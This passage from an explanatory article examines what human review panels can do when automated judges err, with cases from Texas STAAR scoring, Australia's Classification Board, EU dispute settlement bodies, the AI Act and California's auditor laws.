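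Nihar Shah, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, called the comparison with people somewhat unfair, because many of the 2008 reviewers may have stopped looking after finding a fatal flaw, while a model keeps going. Detection rates should also be reported with the number of false alarms, since a model that lists every conceivable fault will find nearly all the planted ones.

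## What a panel can do when it finds an error

A language model may find nearly every error planted in a paper, but someone with the power to correct them must still do so. Some panels can change only a single rating, while others can stop the AI judge altogether.

### Five powers

In the running example's first sample, the panel read 60 answers that mention a deadline and found the judge wrong on 12. If the sample is typical, about 15,000 of the 100,000 answers mention a deadline, and the judge is wrong on about 3,000 of those.

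A panel that can only change individual ratings will correct the 12 wrong ones it found and leave the rest. Correcting the others means re-rating similar cases, and reviewers who have time for 400 answers can't read 15,000. It is more practical to change the rubric or the judge's instructions so that the judge compares every deadline with the official page, then rerun the judge on the 15,000 answers and check a fresh sample. If that takes weeks, the panel may want to suspend the judge in the meantime. It may also want to publish what it found, because some users will already have acted on a wrong date.

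| Power | Records it needs | Deadline | Independence it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change one rating | The answer, both verdicts and the reviewer's reason | While the person affected can still benefit | Authority to overrule the judge without its owner's consent |
| Re-rate similar cases | Every rated item, with its topic and the judge's version | Before anyone relies on the totals | Access to cases the company did not pick |
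| Change the rubric | Old and new versions, with dates | Before the next batch | A say over rules the company wrote |
| Suspend the judge | A current error rate and a limit set in advance | Hours or days | Authority over the people who run the judge |
| Publish the finding | Evidence that outsiders may see | A date the company can't postpone | No company veto |

In *Human review*, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, advises organisations to document their target accuracy and acceptable tolerance, and to log every case in which a reviewer overrides the AI, with the reason. It also advises them to consider a fallback for when reviewers doubt the whole system, and to agree how long the fallback can be used while developers make repairs.

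If an error limit is agreed in advance, the panel doesn't have to argue over each bad result. Suppose the company agrees to suspend the judge if more than 12% of a random sample of 400 ratings are wrong. If the judge still had its usual 8% error rate, only about one sample in 500 would exceed that limit by chance, but if its error rate had risen to 15%, about 95% of samples would.

Even expert reviewers can do little about an error if they have no authority to change the system. In 2020 Ofqual, the English exams regulator, used an algorithm to standardise grades, and about 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), from the European Data Protection Supervisor, notes that Ofqual had an external advisory group but gave it no power to alter how the algorithm was applied. The Royal Statistical Society offered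 to help review the algorithm, and Ofqual responded with non-disclosure agreements and limited engagement.

### Texas: a human score replaces the engine's

Texas uses a scoring engine for written answers in its state school test, STAAR. The Texas Education Agency's *Scoring Process for STAAR Constructed Responses* (2023) describes the procedure. Educators first agree on sample answers that illustrate each score. The engine learns from answers that people have already scored. Before the agency uses it, its scores have to match human scores as often as human scorers match one another.

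The engine scores every English-language answer first, and human scorers then score at least 25% of them to audit the engine. The scorers qualify by studying the sample answers and passing a scoring test. The engine also sends them answers it scored with low confidence, often because they fall between two scores, and unusual answers, such as those that share no vocabulary with its training examples. Whenever a person scores an answer, that score is used instead of the engine's.

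A parent or school official who doubts a score can ask the district to request a human rescore. The district pays a fee unless the score changes. Based on KSAT's figures for spring 2026, about a fifth of requests to rescore reading exams led to a higher score.

The Texas Education Agency's *Texas STAAR RLA Spring 2024 Administration* reports that the scoring engine met the agency's performance criteria for every question on a random sample, but did poorly on the answers it had marked as low-confidence. The agency reasonably takes the poor performance as a sign that the answers going to people are the ones the engine has trouble scoring.

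On ordinary answers, it's less clear that the human score is better. *STAAR Writing ASE Misconceptions and Facts* (2024), from Education Service Center Region 13, which supports Texas schools, reports that on answers from 2023 the engine matched a human scorer at least as often as two humans matched each other. So when the engine and a person disagree, either could be wrong. Letting the human score stand resolves the disagreement but doesn't prove that the engine made a mistake.

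The agency monitors both sets of scores every day. But its 2023 document gives no error rate at which the agency must retrain or stop the engine, and no procedure for rescoring similar answers after a person finds a fault. Up to three quarters of the answers therefore keep the engine's score unless the agency decides to act or someone requests a rescore. The agency is responsible for the scores and also sets the engine's standard and reports whether the engine met it, so this check is not independent.

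Suspending the engine would also be difficult. The Texas Tribune (2024) reported that the agency hired about 6,000 temporary scorers in 2023 and expected to need fewer than 2,000 in 2024. If the engine failed midway through a scoring season, the agency might have to find and train 4,000 people at short notice.

### Australia: a public board revokes a tool's decisions

The Australian Classification Board assigns age ratings to films and computer games. It is independent of government, and the law requires those who appoint its members to consider whether the membership broadly represents the community. Recent members include a former cinema manager, an art valuer and a medical defence lawyer. The Board had the equivalent of 4.6 full-time members in the year to June 2025.

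Companies can also use four automated tools that the responsible minister has approved. Three rate films, one each for Netflix, Amazon and clients of a company called Spherex. The International Age Rating Coalition (IARC) runs the fourth, which rates online and mobile games using a questionnaire that developers fill in, so it isn't AI in the usual sense. Reviewers still face the same problem of volume.

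A tool's decision legally counts as the Board's own. The Board can revoke that decision if it would have given a different rating, or if it considers the accompanying advice, such as "mild violence", misleading, incorrect or grossly inadequate. It must then make a new decision itself. For the IARC tool, the Board has delegated this power to government staff it has trained.

Reviewers choose cases because of complaints, media attention or content that worries the public. For games, they look especially at first-person shooters, gore and simulated gambling. The Classification Board (2025) published these results for the year to June 2025:

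| Tool | Decisions | Checked | Revoked | Revoked with a new age rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IARC | 394,619 | 4,621 | 3,841 (83%) | 2,192 |
| Netflix | 2,237 | 46 | 32 (70%) | 10 |
| Spherex | 1,110 | 19 | 11 (58%) | 4 |
| Amazon | 3,907 | 22 | 7 (32%) | 5 |

The other revocations changed only the advice. For the three film tools, the table includes only what the Board calls thorough checks, which it makes when it already suspects a problem or has received a complaint.

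The 83% therefore doesn't mean the IARC tool gets most games wrong. If all the unchecked decisions were right, the tool was wrong on only 1% of games. The true figure could be far higher, and it can't be worked out from the table. The Board says its targeted approach to games changes more decisions than random selection does. If it published the results for randomly selected games separately, readers could estimate the tool's error rate.

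Targeting is still a good use of the reviewers' time, since it led them to raise the age rating of 1,892 games. But each correction applies only to the game they checked, so similar games that nobody checks keep their ratings.

The Board has some influence over the tools. It gives their owners feedback when it revokes decisions and advises them on how to match its practice. A tool's approval depends on its decisions being broadly consistent with the Board's and with community standards. The Federal Register of Legislation lists a section of the Act on varying or revoking that approval, so a tool that repeatedly fails to meet this standard could lose its approval.

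The Board has no such power over ratings that streaming services take from television broadcasters. The law treats these as the Board's decisions too, but only a separate Review Board can reconsider them. Companies used 1,299 of these ratings in the year to June 2025, and the Review Board reconsidered none.

### The EU: outside bodies recommend a change

Under the EU's Digital Services Act, social media users can appeal to a private body certified by a national regulator when a platform removes a post, suspends an account or leaves up a post they reported. *Out-of-court dispute settlement bodies*, by the Irish media regulator Coimisiún na Meán, says these bodies must have expertise and be independent of both platforms and users, including financially. They have 90 days to decide, or 180 in complex cases, according to *Out-of-court dispute settlement body*, by the Czech telecoms regulator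 CTU.

Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026) covers one of these bodies from April 2025 to March 2026. The centre received more than 24,000 disputes, of which about 12,400 were eligible. For each eligible dispute, it asks the platform for the content, and its staff decide whether the platform followed its own rules. If the platform doesn't send the content within 30 days, the centre may decide in the user's favour by default.

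Of the centre's 10,285 decisions, 7,378 were defaults, made because the platform didn't supply the content. Staff reviewed the content in the other 2,907 and disagreed with the platform 59% of the time. Platforms lost 88% of all cases, but that figure includes the defaults, in which staff didn't review the content. Missing content is the biggest problem in disputes over suspended accounts, where staff could review fewer than 150 of more than 5,000 eligible cases.

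The centre's decisions aren't binding. In March 2026 the organisation Vigilia Tech submitted hundreds of disputes about racist comments on Instagram after a football match between Liverpool and Galatasaray. Many of the comments compared Black players to monkeys, which the platform's rules forbid. The centre overturned the platform's decision in all 20 cases it had reviewed by the time of its report, but several of the comments stayed up. A body with the power to order a re-rating could have dealt with the whole group at once.

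*State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement*, by Eder, Russo and colleagues, examines how often platforms follow such decisions. It uses 2025 data from User Rights, a German appeal body that employs two of the five authors. The other three work for a company that sells content-moderation software. Content ended up as User Rights recommended in nearly 90% of cases at TikTok and about 13% at Meta's platforms. These figures include cases in which User Rights agreed with the platform and nothing had to change. Complainants got what they wanted in 69% of cases at TikTok and under 7% at Meta.

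A platform that loses a dispute doesn't have to correct its automated system. The Digital Services Act lists carrying out dispute decisions as one way for very large platforms to reduce systemic risks, and platforms have to publish the share of decisions they carry out. But Appeals Centre Europe rules on one post at a time and leaves general observations about a platform's policies out of its decisions.

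Organisations that submit many disputes can still expose a systematic error. digiQ, a Slovak group, submitted posts attacking Roma, migrants and other minorities. Most were in Slovak and had either got past automated filters or never been assessed. The centre found that 84% of the posts it reviewed broke the platforms' rules, and it passed examples from digiQ and two other groups to the European Commission. The centre made more than 1,000 decisions on the three groups' disputes, but it knew of only a handful that platforms had carried out.

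### Why the share of successful appeals is not the error rate

People don't appeal at random. The share of appeals that succeed depends on the judge's error rate *e*, but also on how often people appeal wrong decisions (*a<sub>w</sub>*) and right ones (*a<sub>r</sub>*):

$$\text{share of appeals that succeed} = \frac{e \times a_w}{e \times a_w + (1-e) \times a_r}$$

Suppose a platform makes a million decisions and its appeal body never makes a mistake:

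| Wrong decisions | Wrong decisions appealed | Right decisions appealed | Appeals that succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 5% | 0.1% | 51% |
| 2% | 5% | 0.5% | 17% |
| 10% | 1% | 0.1% | 53% |

In the first row, people appeal 1,000 of the 20,000 wrong decisions and 980 of the 980,000 right ones, so about half the appeals succeed even though only 2% of decisions are wrong. In the second, people appeal more of the right decisions, perhaps because the platform has made appealing easier. The success rate falls to 17%, but the decisions are no better. In the third, five times as many decisions are wrong as in the first, yet the success rate is almost the same.

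A fee can also change the success rate of rescore requests. Texas districts pay for a rescore only if the score stays the same, so they have a reason to request one only when they think the score is likely to change.

Published success rates in the EU therefore vary widely, and none of them is the platforms' error rate. The European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026) reports that platforms reversed 30% of the 165 million decisions that users appealed internally. In the first half of 2025, outside bodies overturned 52% of the closed cases about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok. Eder and colleagues give 84.4% for User Rights, or 72.1% counting only cases with a substantive legal review.

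A few frequent complainants can also change a panel's overall rate of disagreement with platforms. Appeals Centre Europe disagreed with the platforms in 68% of the disputes it reviewed from digiQ and the two other groups. These disputes make up over a third of all those it reviewed, and without them its overall rate of disagreement would be about 54% instead of 59%.

### What the law requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act covers human oversight of high-risk AI systems, which include systems that evaluate what students have learned. A European version of the Texas engine would probably count, but a judge that rates chatbot answers for a developer generally would not. Providers must design a high-risk system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. Overseers must therefore be able to change a single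 rating or suspend the system, but Article 14 doesn't require anyone to re-rate similar cases or publish an error rate.

The rule is stricter for systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, such as their faces. Nobody may act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately confirmed it. EU or national lawmakers can exempt police, border, migration and asylum authorities where they consider the requirement disproportionate.

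A second checker helps less when both checkers tend to make the same mistakes. If each wrongly confirms 20% of false matches and their errors are independent, both will confirm only 4%. If the same lookalikes fool both of them, the figure could be as high as 20%. Working separately keeps one checker from copying the other, but both start from the machine's suggested match, which can bias them toward confirming it.

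These duties do not apply yet. The National Law Review reported in July 2026, in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, that an amending law had delayed the high-risk rules. Under that law, the rules apply from 2 December 2027 to uses the Act lists as high-risk, including biometric identification and student assessment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already need safety approval, such as medical devices.

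The ICO's guidance in the UK covers existing data protection law and is more specific about how a panel should work. Organisations should document the sample size and how they choose the sample, give reviewers a manageable caseload, and report test results to senior management. Reviewers should be independent and able to influence senior decisions, and their job descriptions should reflect this. Organisations should also have a way to overturn a reviewer's wrong decisions. The ICO suggests testing reviewers with deliberately misleading information. These are ways of meeting the ICO's expectations, so an organisation that ignores one of them has not necessarily broken the law.

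In 2026 California Governor Gavin Newsom signed one law on standards for "independent verification organizations", which would employ people to audit AI systems, and another that creates a registry of auditors. Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* reports that he also asked a group of experts to advise by November on whether developers of the most powerful systems must let evaluators work inside the company, and whether the state should set standards for an adequate audit. Without such standards, the public could use the registry to see which auditors a company may hire, but not to judge how thorough an audit was.

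### When the company pays the evaluator

Independent evaluators usually work under contract to the developers they assess. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a California legislator behind the new laws, told Jefferson Public Radio that evaluators had said to her, "We have to be careful, because we want them to let us back in." Evaluators can therefore be tempted to soften findings even when no one asks them to.

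Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a think tank, compares this with credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when bond sellers could shop around for the rating they wanted. She proposes that companies and governments pay evaluators from a common fund, an idea Anthropic has also endorsed.

A common fund would remove only part of the pressure on evaluators, who would still have a reason to please the company if it decides which of them to admit. In 2026, more than 200 researchers and evaluators signed a letter asking companies to give several groups the same access as the companies' own safety staff, and to use evaluators who have full editorial control and disclose their conflicts of interest. A company would find it harder to punish one group for a harsh report if several had access.

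Europe's appeal bodies also depend on money from the companies they judge. According to the European Commission, the platform pays all the fees when the user wins. But users choose which body hears their case, and a body known for siding with them could attract more cases, so any financial incentive is more likely to favour users. Fees may not exceed the body's costs, which should weaken that incentive.

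A body's initial funding can matter too. The Stanford Center for Internet and Society notes that Appeals Centre Europe began with a grant from the trust that administers the Oversight Board, a content-appeals body that Meta created and funded. Appeals Centre Europe nevertheless criticises Meta by name in its report for withholding content.

### Can required oversight make things worse?

Legal scholar and data scientist Ben Green argues in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) that rules requiring human oversight can do harm. He surveyed 41 policies and found that they relied on oversight the evidence suggests people can't do well. People often fail to recognise when an algorithm's recommendations are wrong, and when they override the algorithm, they may introduce biases of their own.

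Green also argues that such a rule can do harm, because it legitimises the algorithm. An agency can answer doubts about a faulty system by saying that a person makes the final decision. If the decision then harms someone, that person gets the blame instead of those who built or bought the system. Green would require an agency to justify using the algorithm at all and to show evidence that the planned oversight works. The public would then have a chance to review the plan before the agency goes ahead.

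The EDPS describes a tool called HART, which police in Durham, England, used from 2017 to predict whether suspects would reoffend. Officers made the final decision about custody or rehabilitation, but they frequently followed the tool. Their formal power to disagree was therefore weak evidence of an independent check. Their frequent agreement doesn't by itself show that they were wrong to follow the tool, since officers would also often agree with a good one.

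One reply is to test oversight before relying on it. Researchers writing in The Parliament Magazine want the AI Act to require such tests, partly because some people do correct bad advice, as the British child welfare experts did. Green also asks for evidence, so the remaining disagreement is about who has to provide it and whether a failed test would stop the system. If an agency can fail the test and keep using the system, it still has the excuse that Green describes.

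Another option is to give reviewers real authority. The EDPS and the ICO both stress this, and the Ofqual case shows why. In Australia, reviewers with binding powers replaced thousands of automated decisions in a year. But authority doesn't help reviewers who fail to notice an error. In the Joint Research Centre's hiring and lending experiment, professionals were free to reject the discriminatory AI's advice, but it still shifted their choices towards men.

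Green's criticism applies most strongly when one person must approve each decision with little time and no feedback. A panel that checks random samples and planted errors can measure how many errors it misses, which answers part of his objection. But if the panel finds that the judge is wrong on 3,000 deadlines and can change only the 12 ratings it has read, the company can still advertise human review while users keep missing their deadlines.
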